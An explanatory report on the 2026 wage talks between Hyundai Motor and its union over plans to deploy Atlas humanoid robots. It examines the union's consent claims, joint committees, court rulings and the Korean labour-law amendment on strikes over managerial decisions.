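# Collective bargaining over humanoid robots at Hyundai Motor in 2026

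## The company, the union and the robot

Hyundai Motor is a South Korean carmaker, and about 39,600 of its workers belong to one union, which negotiates their pay with the company every year. In 2026 the two sides also negotiated over a new subject, humanoid robots, which are built roughly in the shape of a person so that they can work in places laid out for people. In January Hyundai Motor Group, which includes the carmaker, announced that a humanoid called Atlas would start work in its car plants in 2028. The union said that no such robot would enter a workplace without an agreement between union and management. Formal talks opened in May, broke down in June, continued through a summer of strikes and ended in a settlement that union members ratified on 31 August.

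Hyundai Motor Group includes the carmaker Hyundai Motor, its sister carmaker Kia, the parts maker Hyundai Mobis, the logistics company Hyundai Glovis and Boston Dynamics, the American firm that makes Atlas. The Group drew up the robot plan, but Hyundai Motor negotiates with the union.

Most of the events took place in Ulsan, a port city in south-east Korea where Hyundai Motor has built cars for six decades. The company also has Korean plants at Asan and Jeonju, and a research centre at Namyang. On 3 December 2026 it held the opening ceremony for an electric vehicle plant at Ulsan, its first new factory in Korea since Asan in 1996. The plant cost 2.6 trillion won ($1.9 billion) and can build up to 200,000 vehicles a year, which raises Hyundai's Korean capacity above 2 million, as Nam reports in *Hyundai Motor completes $1.9 bil. EV plant in Ulsan* (2026). Hyundai was therefore adding capacity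 in Korea while it bargained over robots, but its profits were under strain. Operating profit for the first quarter of 2026 fell 30.8 percent after US tariffs, according to the Korea Times reporter Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*.

### The union and its leader

The union's full name is the Hyundai Motor branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union. It had 39,638 members when it balloted them on the settlement, according to Choi (2026), *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*. The roll for its leadership election the previous December had 42,593 names.

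Lee Jong-cheol won that election with 17,879 votes, or 54.6 percent of those cast, to Lim Bugyu's 14,228, according to Asiae's *4.5-Day Workweek and Progressive Severance Pay*. He had joined Hyundai in 1996 and held several union posts, including head of the Plant 4 division at Ulsan and member of the bargaining committee, but he had never run to lead the union. His reputation as a hardliner comes partly from a suspended prison sentence he received in 2008 over protests against changes to labour law.

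Lee Jong-cheol campaigned on a 35-hour week, which meant one hour less a day for production workers. He also promised more hiring, severance pay that rises with length of service, and a bonus of 800 percent of monthly pay. Asiae lists no pledge about robots, and the Group did not present its plan for Atlas until nearly four weeks after the election. Still, having just promised more hiring, Lee was unlikely to welcome a machine meant for production work.

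### The plan for Atlas

The Group presented the plan on 5 January 2026 at CES, the yearly technology show in Las Vegas. Its press release described Atlas as a general-purpose worker that can fit into existing factories (Hyundai Motor Group, 2026). The robot has 56 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements, and hands with a sense of touch. It can lift 50 kilograms and change its own batteries, and the Group says people can teach it most tasks in under a day. These figures are the Group's own, and Atlas was not yet in regular use on a car line.

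The Group plans to start Atlas in 2028 on parts sequencing, which means sorting parts into the order in which they will be fitted to cars on the assembly line. By 2030 it wants Atlas to assemble components. Heavy loads, repetitive movements and "other complex operations" are to follow, without a set date. The Group says it will validate the robot process by process, starting where the gains in safety and quality are already proven. Its stated aim is to "progressively scale adoption across entire production sites".

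The first site is Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America, a car plant near Savannah, Georgia, usually called the Metaplant. Boston Dynamics (2026) confirmed this four days after the CES presentation and said it hoped for "further global expansion by 2030".

The Group also wants the capacity to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028 and plans a new American factory of that size. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* treats all 30,000 as Atlas. The Group's own phrase is "robot units", and Boston Dynamics also makes Spot, a four-legged inspection robot, and Stretch, which unloads boxes in warehouses. Some of the 30,000 may therefore not be humanoids. The factory is part of a $26 billion US investment programme. The Group has also promised to invest 125.2 trillion won in Korea over five years from 2026, with AI-powered robotics as the main focus, but the January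 release does not break that sum down by plant.

By September the Group also intended to place about 25,000 Atlas robots on its own Hyundai and Kia production lines worldwide over the next few years, as Lee reported in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026). That number is equal to more than 60 percent of the union's membership, although the robots would be spread over two carmakers and several countries. The Group's training centre for the robots, on the Metaplant site, imitates a working car factory. It ran as a pilot from June and went into full operation on 22 September, with Atlas learning to prepare materials and sort parts by assembly order. The Group plans to expand the centre to roughly ten times its present size, with work on a separate building due in 2027.

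### No decision on the Korean plants

None of this commits the Group to putting Atlas in a Korean factory. The January release names only one car plant as a destination, the Metaplant, and otherwise refers to the Group's "global network". Some Korean journalists still took the plan to include Korea. In June, Lee described it as covering the major production lines "here and abroad". Both readings are fair. A plan for entire production sites across a global network would eventually reach Ulsan, but that is a long-run ambition, and in July Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) reported that Hyundai had not yet made a decision about humanoids at its domestic plants.

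That still seems to have been the position in early December. The timetable in 권 (2026), *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다*, a Korean report of 30 October, again starts in the United States in 2028 and reaches parts assembly by 2030. The next new destination to emerge was GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for other companies and will test Atlas from 2027, according to 권 (2026), *현대차 아틀라스, 반도체 공장 간다···로봇 사업 외연 확장*.

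The new plant at Ulsan would have been an obvious place to announce humanoids for Korea, but the accounts of its opening mention none, though they describe much other automation. Nam counted twelve collaborative robots, a type designed to work close to people, on the part of the line that installs the drive system and the high-voltage battery. *로봇팔 누비고 장인 손길 더하고⋯현대차 전동화 '마더팩토리' 가보니* (설, 2026), by a second reporter who walked the line that day, describes a large robot arm that used a camera to find its position and fitted roof linings without human help, while driverless carts delivered the parts. People fitted the door trim, attached the emblems and checked the paint and the gaps between panels. These accounts cover only the plant as it opened, and Hyundai could add humanoids later.

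Hyundai calls the site a "mother factory", where it will prove new production methods before passing them to its other plants. Atlas is instead starting in Georgia, where its training and first job are both located. So in 2026 the union was bargaining over a robot that nobody had yet scheduled for its members' workplaces.

### How the bargaining works

Hyundai Motor and the union hold wage talks every year to set base pay, bonuses and one-off payments. They reopen the collective agreement less often. This is a standing written contract on working conditions, staffing and the union's own rights. When they reopen it, they negotiate it together with that year's pay. In other years it stays in force unchanged while they settle pay.

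A bargaining round begins with an introductory meeting, followed by sessions between the two negotiating teams. In 2026 the first meeting was on 6 May. If the sessions fail, the union can declare a breakdown, and it did so at the eleventh session, on 12 June, as Choi reported in *Hyundai Motor Company labor union declares breakdown in this year's wage negotiations* (2026). Three days later the union applied to the Central Labor Relations Commission, the state body that mediates labour disputes. The mediators concluded that the two sides were too far apart for a settlement proposal, and Financial News (2026) reported that this gave the union the right to strike. By then more than 86 percent of the members had voted for a walkout.

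The same teams keep bargaining after a strike begins. Their seventeenth session ran overnight into 25 August and produced a tentative agreement, according to the Edaily reporter Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Reaches Tentative Labor-Management Agreement*. A tentative agreement binds neither side until the members approve it in a vote, and if they reject it, the negotiators have to resume talks. Approval is not guaranteed at Hyundai. Choi reports that on 31 August, 61.55 percent voted in favour and 38.23 percent against, on a turnout of 78.63 percent. The margin was narrower in 2023, a year without a strike, when 58.8 percent voted in favour, according to Asiae's *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement*.

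### A wage year

What the union could hope to get on robots in 2026 depended heavily on whether the collective agreement was open for renegotiation, because that agreement already contains a clause on new technology. Press reports are inconsistent about whether it was. In his English report on the tentative deal, Edaily's Lee wrote of "wage and collective bargaining negotiations", which would suggest that everything was open for negotiation. Financial News used much the same phrase in July.

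Most of the evidence, however, suggests that the 2026 talks were wage bargaining rather than combined bargaining over wages and the collective agreement. Financial News said the spring sessions were meant to conclude "the 2026 wage agreement". Yonhap, the national news agency, also called the August deal a wage agreement, in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The Korean wording is stronger evidence because Korean has separate everyday terms for the two kinds of bargaining. 이데일리's *현대차 "피지컬AI, 로보틱스 도입 필요성에 노사 공감"* (2026), published by Edaily's Korean service on the same morning as its English report, uses *imgeum gyoseop*, "wage bargaining". The broader English phrase looks like a loose label for the yearly round, since Choi uses both "tentative wage agreement" and "tentative collective bargaining agreement" for the same deal within a few lines.

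The union wanted a higher bonus, and the two sides agreed to return to it "during collective bargaining in 2027", in the words of Edaily's Lee. That wording suggests that collective bargaining in the full sense was not already under way. Asiae, by contrast, called the 2023 deal a "wage and collective agreement". The years 2023 and 2027 would fit a contract renegotiated every second year, though two dates are weak evidence for a rule.

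2026 was most likely a wage-only year, in which the standing clauses on technology were not formally open to renegotiation. The union could still raise the subject of robots. Its 2026 demands included "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI", and Choi mentions "separate demands" that went to management in a package with the pay claim. Matters other than pay enter wage-year talks in this way, and the August deal also covered hiring and the retirement age. A promise won this way is separate from the collective agreement and does not change its wording. The clause on new technology therefore applied unchanged throughout the 2026 dispute, and the next regular opportunity to rewrite it appears to be the 2027 round.

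## What the existing agreements require before new technology arrives

In January the union claimed a right of consent, the strongest right a union can have over a company's plans, which means the company cannot go ahead without the union's agreement. Under a right of consultation, the company has to discuss a plan with the union but can go ahead over its objections. A right of notification is weaker still, and only requires the company to tell the union what it intends. If the collective agreement already gave the union a right of consent over new technology, the union was restating the contract when it issued its warning about Atlas; otherwise, it was asking for something new.

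The wording of the clause on new technology would settle what the company must do before introducing it, but newspaper reports of the dispute do not quote the clause or give its article number, the notice the company must give or the rule for a deadlock. The available evidence is how the company and the union have handled transfers, outsourcing and new production methods, and what the union asked for in 2026. This indirect evidence suggests that the union has a real joint say over what happens to workers when production changes, but it is much less clear whether the union can veto the introduction of a machine.

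The collective agreement in force in January 2026 was probably only a few months old. In September 2025 union members were voting on a deal that covered both pay and the collective agreement, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor, at a Crossroads for This Year's Wage and Collective Agreement* (2025). The 2023 deal also covered both, so a two-year cycle looks more likely. The whole contract was therefore last up for negotiation about four months before the Group announced a start date for Atlas.

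### Consultation, agreement and joint resolution

The similar-looking Korean terms *hyeobui* (consultation) and *habui* (agreement) mark the difference between having to discuss a plan and having to agree on it. Korean labour contracts also use a third formula, *simui-uigyeol* ("deliberate and resolve"), which gives the decision to a joint committee. If company and union have equal votes on the committee, nothing passes without support from both sides, so the formula can work much like a right of consent, but only if the company has to wait for the resolution. If the contract doesn't say what happens when the committee fails to reach one, management can argue that it has done its duty by trying, while the union argues that the plan cannot go ahead. A court may also read a consent clause more narrowly than the union does.

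The union's January newsletter used the stronger word, saying that not one robot could enter without *habui* between labour and management, according to 김 (2026) in *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼*. It called both robot automation and the transfer of production overseas "one-way traffic". The article mentions no clause that either would have broken.

By the summer the wording had changed. According to 설 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 하계휴가 이후 협상 재개…8월 제시안이 임단협 분수령*, the union was demanding that the company be obliged to hold prior consultation (*hyeobui*) on AI and robots and guarantee jobs and working conditions affected by the technology. A month earlier, 이데일리 had reported that the two sides were close to a special accord on the company's future businesses, from the introduction of AI to the running of electric vehicle plants. In its headline, the newspaper wrote that the company would consult the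 union on these matters, again using the word *hyeobui*.

The simplest explanation for the union's summer demand for consultation is that the existing terms did not clearly give it a right of consent, at least over AI and robots. A union that already held a firm right of consent over new machinery would gain little from a promise of consultation. But the union may have wanted to be involved earlier, before management had fixed its plans, or it may have wanted the contract to name AI because the existing clause was written with ordinary machinery in mind. Reporters also use "consultation" and "consent" loosely. The demand is therefore some evidence that the union lacked a clear veto, but it isn't decisive.

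The eighth bargaining session, in June, also suggests that the union has no clear contractual veto over new technology. Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks* reports that the union asked for joint discussions on the job insecurity that AI might cause. The company answered that current laws, including the Personal Information Protection Act and the AI Basic Act, already gave enough protection, and that it was too early to predict the effect on employment. The article does not report either side citing the collective agreement on this issue. When the same session turned to bus fares, however, management relied on a 1995 labour-management agreement under which union members pay half the cost of their transport, so negotiators at Hyundai do cite old agreements when it helps them. If the union had a clear veto, the AI discussion would have been a natural moment to cite it, although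 a short newspaper account of a long meeting may well have left that out.

### What the Employment Stability Committee decides

The Employment Stability Committee, a joint body of the company and union, holds much of the practical power over changes in production. It had a more substantial role in 2026 than in 2019, when the two sides launched a committee under that name to discuss the shift to electric cars.

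The 2019 committee met monthly and took advice from outside experts. Kim's *Changing Labor Relations at Hyundai Motor Company Amid Future Cars and COVID-19* reports that the experts expected changes in production technology to cut Hyundai's manufacturing workforce by about 20 percent by 2025. By October 2019 the two sides had reached what Kim calls a partial consensus. They accepted that the workforce would shrink through natural attrition, with the company not replacing everyone who retired, and that the remaining workers would need retraining and new posts. A second round began in 2020, with seven outside advisers, to work out how to do this.

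The consensus did not cover the number of workers. Woo, in *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management, Dongchaeimong*, puts the retirements expected by 2025 at more than 14,000, or about 30 percent of production workers. The union wanted the company to replace them, and the company said it would not hire. The committee was a place to discuss forecasts. Nothing in either account suggests that it could impose a decision on hiring, and both sides remained free to pursue their own policies.

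In 2026 the committee was negotiating binding terms. On 26 June, after at least six sessions, the company and the union agreed on how to treat workers affected by the demolition and rebuilding of part of the Ulsan complex. Herald Business describes the terms in some detail, and they give the union different rights on different subjects.

The two sides agreed on specific rules for transfers. The company will give the affected technical workers priority in three rounds of regular transfers, starting with those closest to retirement, and priority again if they want to return once the new plant is ready. The deal also suspends some of the usual conditions for a transfer, including a minimum of two years in the current department and an age limit for the electric vehicle factory. This implies that there were standing transfer rules, and management went through the committee to relax them.

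The dates for ending production of the current models are lower on the scale, and the company will decide them "in consultation with the union". The detailed schedules for the site, including the layout, equipment installation and test runs, are lower still. The company will explain these schedules to the union and carry them out "in accordance with collective bargaining procedures".

A robot is equipment, so that last item comes closest to the Atlas question. The second half of the sentence refers back to the procedures of collective bargaining, which may give the union a stronger right than the explanation the item seems to promise. The English wording is also unreliable, since one English word can stand for either of the two Korean ones.

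The deal left open the redistribution of seat production and the movement of car models between plants, which the committee kept the power to settle. The two sides also put off the question of how to treat workers during the roughly 40 months of rebuilding. The union wanted a guarantee of extended paid leave and limits on unilateral transfers. The union has strong control over transfers in practice, but its request for limits suggests that the collective agreement may not rule out unilateral transfers in every case.

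The union won less on staffing levels. If too few workers return to the rebuilt plant, transfers and new hires will fill the remaining places, but the deal does not specify the total number of places. Critics within the union complained that it set no staffing levels for individual departments, and some of them feared that the greater automation planned for the plant would eventually reduce the workforce.

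### Outsourcing and production abroad

The committee also deals with work that leaves Hyundai's own plants. In June 2026 it was considering a plan to cut transmission output at Ulsan from 360,000 units a year to about 200,000 and move the work to Hyundai Transys, a parts maker in the same group. According to *Hyundai Motor seeks to cut Ulsan transmission output by 45%* (Jung, 2026), the union objected that the company was giving away the plant's best machining lines, and some workers refused overtime. In return, management was reportedly prepared to offer Ulsan part of the transmission work for the Palisade hybrid, a large SUV.

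That offer shows that management wanted the union's acceptance, but not that the contract required it. Overtime refusals could be costly, so management would have had reason to make an offer even if the union had only a right to consultation. Jung does not report what would happen if the committee failed to agree.

On 18 June the committee also discussed moving production of cars for North America from Korea to the United States, Herald Business reports. The company was considering moving about 200,000 vehicles, mainly hybrid Tucsons and Palisades, according to Herald Business' *Production overhaul for next year at risk as wage talks collapse*. The new electric vehicle plant at Ulsan can build that many cars in a year.

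The January newsletter is some evidence that the union's right here is weak. 김 reports that the union said two of the Korean plants were short of work because the company had already moved production to the Metaplant, and that it presented the move as made without agreement. If that is accurate, the union either had no consent right over production abroad or could not enforce it. The June discussions at least show that the company was willing to bring the next transfer to the committee.

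From the union's point of view, the record on new working methods in Korea is better. In 2020 Hyundai introduced One-Kit, a production method that was expected to reduce employment. Woo and Kim, in *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'*, write that the union's consent, above all, made it possible. One-Kit is the nearest thing to a precedent for Atlas because it changed how people work rather than where. But Woo and Kim may have meant only that the method, like most changes in a car plant, would have been hard to introduce against the union's opposition.

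### What the special agreements add

In some bargaining rounds, the company and the union also sign a special agreement on the company's long-term plans. The 2022 agreement covered future investment in domestic factories, and a 2025 accord covered what the two sides called co-development. In these two documents, the company and the union approved the Ulsan rebuilding in broad terms, according to Herald Business, and left the treatment of the workers to the committee.

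A third agreement, from 2023, concerned new businesses. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management, Special Agreement for Future Co-Growth* describes it as a more detailed version of plans the two sides had already accepted in outline. It was partly meant to prepare for the loss of engine and transmission jobs as Hyundai moved to electric cars. It also addressed a plan for a flexible new factory, which the newspaper thought might build convertibles and limited editions in small numbers.

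Large changes have usually begun with a special agreement on the principle, followed by committee talks on the people affected and then talks in each plant division on the details. The reports on the 2022, 2023 and 2025 agreements mention no terms on humanoid robots, so the first stage seems to have been missing for Atlas in January 2026. The accord that 이데일리 described in July would have partly filled that gap, for AI though not for robots by name.

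Once management has promised in a written agreement to invest in a Korean plant, the union can hold it to that promise and start bargaining over jobs years before construction begins. But the promise doesn't determine how many people will work there. Two special agreements covered the rebuilding, yet the committee finished its work in June without settling staffing levels or pay during the shutdown.

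### An Atlas proposal at Ulsan

In January 2026, Hyundai's managers did not propose using Atlas for parts sequencing, its planned first job in Georgia, at any of the existing Ulsan plants. But the way the company handled the rebuilding and the transmission plan gives a fair idea of how it would have handled such a proposal.

Management would first have told the union, possibly by explaining the equipment, the schedule and the test runs, as it promised to do for the rebuilt plant. The union could have objected publicly at this stage, but an explanation alone does not give it the right to withhold consent.

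The proposal would then have gone to the Employment Stability Committee if it affected jobs. If Atlas replaced the people who sort the parts, the committee would have to deal with their transfers, as it has in similar cases. But if management tried out one robot without reducing the number of workers, nobody would move and no production would leave the plant. "Not a single robot" was meant to prevent such a trial, but past practice gives the union very little to rely on in that case, so it would have to fall back on the technology clause itself.

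If the sorters' jobs were at stake, the committee would have had to decide where they could go, who had priority and whether to relax the usual conditions for a transfer. This would have been the union's best chance to stop the proposal. In June, management settled the transfer terms with the union well over a year before demolition was due to start, and it would presumably have wanted the same security before bringing in robots. The union could have delayed the robots for some time by refusing terms, and perhaps made the plan too troublesome to pursue.

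The union's position would have been weaker if the sorters worked for a subcontractor. When the union tried to discuss the conditions of indirectly employed workers in June, the company refused, saying subcontracted workers were not a party to the talks. Management might have refused to discuss replacing subcontracted sorters with Atlas for the same reason.

Even if the committee agreed, the plant's own managers and union representatives would have had to work out the details. In the rebuilding deal, the two sides left such matters to separate talks in each affected unit. Whatever the contract said about consent, the affected workers could have made those talks difficult by refusing overtime, as some did over transmissions.

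The rebuilding suggests one possible outcome if the committee did not agree. The company and union could not settle how workers would be treated during the shutdown, so they postponed that question but kept September 2027 as the start of demolition. Management could have offered the same bargain on Atlas, with a date for the robots set first and the consequences negotiated later. To avoid this, the union would have needed a clause that forbade any start before full agreement, or it would have to have been willing to refuse the date.

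In January the union could not have called a strike over the year's wage talks, because the talks had not begun. It gained the right to strike in that round only on 25 June. In the first months of the year, its power over an Atlas proposal would have come from the committee, the technology clause and the company's wish to avoid disruption on the production lines.

### The same robot in Georgia

The company can follow a much shorter process to introduce the robot at the Metaplant in Georgia. The Asia Business Daily (2026) reports that the union declared the robot unwelcome "no matter the circumstances", but none of the accounts of the dispute describes the company waiting for the union's approval at any step of the Georgia plan.

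Hyundai has long managed its workers abroad differently from those in Korea. Jo (2018) compared the overseas plants of Hyundai and Toyota and found that both companies had adapted their personnel management to the institutions of the host country. The study predates the Metaplant in Georgia and does not cover robots, but its findings make it unlikely that an arrangement such as the Employment Stability Committee would automatically extend to that plant.

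The committee can discuss effects on Korea. If Hyundai wants to move a car model from Ulsan to Georgia, the union can argue about the jobs that would go with it, as it was doing in June. But using robots only to sort parts for cars that the Metaplant already builds doesn't change any Korean worker's post or take work from a Korean line. The union may still suspect that robots will make production in Georgia cheaper and draw more of it there. Under the practice in 2026, though, it could raise this in the committee only when the company proposed to move the cars, and by then Atlas might have been in use for years.

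## What Korean law lets a union demand, block or strike over

Korean law requires a large employer to consult its workers about new machinery but gives them no veto. A union that wants a veto has to negotiate it into a contract. Courts usually enforce such contracts, though they have sometimes interpreted "agreement" in them as requiring only consultation. Under the separate law on strikes, a union normally could not strike over a managerial decision until March 2026, when an amendment relaxed that rule during the dispute. Unions, employers and lawyers still disagree about how much it did so.

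### The duty to consult

A Korean workplace with 30 or more regular employees must have a labour-management council, which has equal numbers of members from each side and must meet every three months. The council is a consultative body under the Act on the Promotion of Employees' Participation and Cooperation, and Article 5 of the Act leaves the union's own bargaining unaffected.

Article 20 of the Act lists subjects for consultation, including the introduction of new machinery and technology, and the general approach to transfers, retraining and dismissals that have managerial or technical causes. Introducing a humanoid robot in a Korean car plant would clearly come under the first, even as a trial of one robot, although such a trial might give Hyundai's Employment Stability Committee nothing to decide.

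The duty is weak, however. Article 21 has a shorter list of subjects that require a council resolution, which includes the basic plan for training workers but not new machinery. An employer that installs a machine without raising it in the council faces no specific fine, and the Act does not void the decision. The Act penalizes other failures, such as not holding the quarterly meetings (up to 2 million won, or about $1,500) or not carrying out a resolution (up to 10 million won), but these sums are very small for a company of Hyundai's size.

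### How far courts enforce an agreement

A collective agreement gives the union much more. Article 33 of the Trade Union Act invalidates any part of an employment contract or the company's work rules that conflicts with the agreement's standards on working conditions (Yang, Kim and colleagues, *Employment 2025*, 2025). If the two sides disagree about what a clause means, they can ask a labour relations commission for its view. The commissions interpret this power as covering only terms already written into the agreement, so they would be unlikely to fill a gap in Hyundai's technology clause.

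The best evidence of how far courts will go is a case about an unusual clause in Hyundai's own agreement. Under Article 97, if a union member died because of work, the company had to hire one close relative within six months of a request, unless that relative was disqualified. Kia had a similar clause. A man who had worked for Kia for 23 years before moving to Hyundai died of leukaemia in 2010, and an official panel linked the disease to benzene at Kia. One of his children sued for a job at Kia or, failing that, at Hyundai. Two lower courts held that the clauses were void as contrary to public order, partly because they passed jobs down within families.

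The full bench of the Supreme Court disagreed, by 11 votes to 2, in *2016다248998 손해배상 등* (2020). The majority reasoned that the constitution protects collective bargaining, so judges should hesitate to strike out what a company and a union have freely agreed. An employer may choose whom to hire, and it may also promise to limit that choice. The two dissenting judges accepted that such a promise did not violate the employer's freedom, but objected that it disadvantaged other job seekers.

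A company can bind itself on whom it hires, and there seems to be no reason to treat its choice of machines differently. A clause that clearly required the union's consent to humanoid robots would therefore probably be valid. The dissenters' main objection would not apply, since the clause would not take a job from an outside applicant.

The ruling has limits, though. The majority relied partly on how rarely the clause applied. Hyundai had hired 52 relatives under it since the 1990s, and they made up only 11 of its roughly 18,000 recruits between 2013 and 2019. The court left open that a clause could be void if it restricted the employer too severely, and a permanent ban on humanoids in every plant would restrict Hyundai far more than 11 hires in seven years. The majority also treated the clause as compensation for a fatal accident, which made it a working condition. According to the court's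 press release, the judges did not rule on clauses that favour the children of retired or long-serving workers. They also did not have to decide what Article 97 meant, because its wording was clear.

The judgment also gives firmer evidence of the two-year bargaining cycle, because the judges found that Hyundai and Kia had each renewed their agreements every two years since the 1990s.

### When "agreement" means consultation

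If Hyundai and the union went to court over the technology clause, they would probably argue more about what it means than whether it is valid. Korean judges have interpreted consent clauses differently, depending largely on what the union has to consent to.

Courts read the word "agreement" most literally in dismissal cases. In a 2007 judgment (case 2005두8788), the Supreme Court held that if a company has promised to dismiss people only with the union's agreement, a dismissal without it is void in principle. If the contract requires only consultation, the company must hear the union's opinion, but failing to do so does not usually void the dismissal.

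Even a union with a real right of consent must use it in good faith. In the 2007 case, the court gave examples of abuse. In one, a serious betrayal by the union caused the company to fail to follow the required procedure. In another, a worker had plainly committed serious misconduct and caused the company great loss, and the union refused consent without giving reasons, although the company had sincerely tried to reach agreement.

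Judges are more cautious when a clause seems to give away control of the business. In a 2002 case over restructuring at the state corporation that prints Korea's banknotes (99도5380), the Supreme Court warned against treating a single clause containing the word "agreement" as a surrender of managerial power. A court should examine how the clause came about, what the rest of the contract provides and whether the union also shares responsibility for running the business. It can then decide that "agreement" meant only a duty to consult seriously.

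This test could help Hyundai, because the union does not share responsibility for the company's investments and the company could argue that no management would have intended to let the union veto a whole class of machines. The union's best answer would be a 2014 Supreme Court judgment (case 2011두20406) that upheld a company's promise to limit layoffs. The court accepted that restructuring was a managerial matter, but held that a company could voluntarily bargain over it and then had to keep any agreement it made, unless circumstances had changed drastically.

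A clause that protected named jobs from robots would resemble that promise closely and would be fairly safe in court. A clause that only required "agreement" on new technology would be closer to the 2002 case, and the union could easily lose. Even if the union did have a veto, the company could accuse it of abusing that veto if it refused every robot regardless of the terms. It is uncertain how well that argument would work, because the courts developed the abuse doctrine mainly in dismissal cases.

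### Strikes against managerial decisions

The 2002 case also set out the older rule on strikes over layoffs and mergers of business units. The Supreme Court held that these were high-level managerial decisions and, in principle, not a subject for collective bargaining. A strike to prevent them was therefore unlawful, even if they would inevitably change working conditions. The exception was a decision management made without urgent need or good reason, and with an improper motive.

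Under that rule, the union could have demanded that Hyundai keep robots out, and Hyundai could have agreed. But if Hyundai had refused to discuss the demand, the union could not lawfully have gone on strike over it, though it could still have done so for higher pay.

The amendment that relaxed the rule is usually called the Yellow Envelope law, after the envelopes supporters used to send money to Ssangyong Motor workers facing a damages order over a strike. Japan's labour ministry traces the law's history in *大韓民国（Republic of Korea）*. President Yoon Suk Yeol vetoed it twice. The National Assembly passed it in August 2025, after Yoon's removal and the election of Lee Jae-myung. It took effect on 10 March 2026, between the union's January warning and the first bargaining session in May.

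Article 2 of the Trade Union Act now counts a disagreement over "business management decisions that affect working conditions" as a labour dispute. It also counts an employer's clear breach of a collective agreement on certain subjects, including pay, working hours, dismissal and safety. Technology clauses are not on that list, so breaching one would not automatically give the union grounds to strike. The amendment also restricts claims for damages against strikers and widens the definition of an employer.

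For some time, employers had feared the wording on business decisions. *노동조합법 2·3조 개정 주요 질의답변* (2025), a question-and-answer paper from the month before the vote, includes the question of whether companies would need a union's permission to expand a plant or invest abroad.

### What the labour ministry counts as a dispute

The Ministry of Employment and Labor issued general guidance in February 2026 and a more detailed guideline on 3 September. The ministry said a company does not have to bargain over a decision to adopt AI or automation equipment, but does have to bargain over the layoffs and transfers it can foresee as a result, as 이 (2026) reported in *정부 “영업이익 N% 성과급, 파업 대상 아니다”…AI 도입·공장 이전도 경영권 인정*. Hyundai's union ratified its settlement three days before the September guideline came out, so the negotiators had only the February guidance.

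The ministry's test depends on how far a plan has advanced. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026), in *고용노동부 ‘경영성과급 등 노동쟁의 대상 시행지침’ 발표*, explains that a decision stays outside compulsory bargaining while it creates only a possibility that working conditions will change, even if the company has announced it. Bargaining becomes compulsory once a staffing plan or similar detail makes the effects objectively foreseeable. An unfinished plan is enough if someone has confirmed or announced that the company is drawing it up. The union can then bargain over transfers, job security, working hours and the safety of new working methods.

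The lawyer 김 (2026) writes in *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나* that a demand not to put robots in a factory, which is very close to the union's January slogan, does not by itself oblige the company to bargain. But the union can insist on bargaining over the resulting changes if the new technology reduces three shifts to two, or if it eliminates a particular job and the company has definite plans to move the people who do it.

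### Whether the Atlas plan would qualify

Under the ministry's test, neither part of the Atlas plan would have justified a strike in 2026. The work in Georgia would not directly change working conditions in Korea, and Hyundai had made no decision on the Korean plants, so there was no staffing plan to discuss.

The union's strongest reply is that transfers and working hours were already working conditions under the old law, so the Assembly seems to have achieved little by adding business decisions to the statute if the amendment covers only their effects. The Act also doesn't require those effects to be immediate. The union could argue that cheaper production in Georgia would draw work away from Ulsan, and that if it had to wait for a staffing plan, it could bargain only after management had bought the robots.

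Other critics think the ministry has read the law too narrowly. Sarangbang, a Korean human rights group, opposed the draft of the general guidance partly because it reduced the range of possible disputes. *'N% 성과급' 파업 대상 제외했지만…노동계·경제계 모두 "불만"* (박, 2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Trade Unions wanted the September guideline scrapped and argued that the ministry could not use it to limit constitutional rights. The federation objected mainly to the rules on bonuses, and Hyundai's union belongs to a rival confederation, but the constitutional argument applies equally to robots.

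Employers can answer that almost every investment eventually affects somebody's work, so if a remote effect were enough, a union could demand talks on nearly anything a company did, such as the Georgia plan. They can also rely on the constitutional protection of business freedom. 양주열, another lawyer at Shin & Kim, adds in *'근로조건 영향 없는' 경영상 결정은 교섭 대상 아니다?* (2026) that the law must make clear when the duty to bargain applies, because an employer can face criminal punishment for wrongly refusing.

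The Korea Employers Federation argues for an even narrower rule that would also exclude transfers caused by new plants or new technology from the scope of disputes, according to Financial News' *KEF* (2026). 박 reports the federation's example of a chip maker that builds a new factory but cannot open it on time because of a dispute over moving experienced staff. Hyundai could make the same argument about its new plant at Ulsan.

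The employers' case is stronger on the Georgia plan, because its effect on Ulsan depends on later decisions about where to build cars. The union's claim over the plan for Korea fails even on its own reading of the Act, which refers to decisions, because Hyundai had not made one. Neither conclusion is certain. The ministry's guideline does not bind the courts, and *'N% 성과급' 쟁의 대상서 제외···재계 "배치전환 우려 여전"* (신, 2026) reported continuing arguments over its legal force. Shin & Kim advise companies not to refuse talks merely because a demand conflicts with the guideline.

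A decision could also be hard to separate from its effects. 양주열 imagines a union that opposes an investment and also refuses all transfers connected with it. Hyundai's union could do much the same by changing its demand from "no robots without agreement" to "no transfers of parts sorters without agreement". Once Hyundai had a staffing plan for the sorters, the second demand would be a proper subject for bargaining, and a strike over it could delay the robots just as effectively. Shin & Kim suspect the guideline may therefore only postpone such strikes.

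A trial of one robot at Ulsan could give the union narrower grounds to bargain. If people had to work differently around the robot, the union could bargain over safety even if nobody changed jobs.

### Workers employed by subcontractors

Atlas's first job is parts sequencing, and Korean courts have already ruled on who employs the people who do that work at Hyundai. In October 2022 the Supreme Court decided claims by about 1,580 subcontracted workers at Hyundai and Kia. 강선희 (2023), in a case note for the Korea Labor Institute, explains that the courts treated even workers away from the conveyor belt, including parts sequencers, as working under Hyundai's direction. Hyundai controlled their work through specification sheets and sequencing monitors, and the speed of the main line determined how much they had to do. The workers either already counted as Hyundai employees or could require Hyundai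 to hire them, depending on when they had started.

Hyundai therefore cannot assume that replacing a subcontractor's sorters with robots concerns only itself and the subcontractor. However, the rulings depended on how Hyundai organised the work at the time, and the court sent some claims by second-tier subcontractors' workers back for closer examination.

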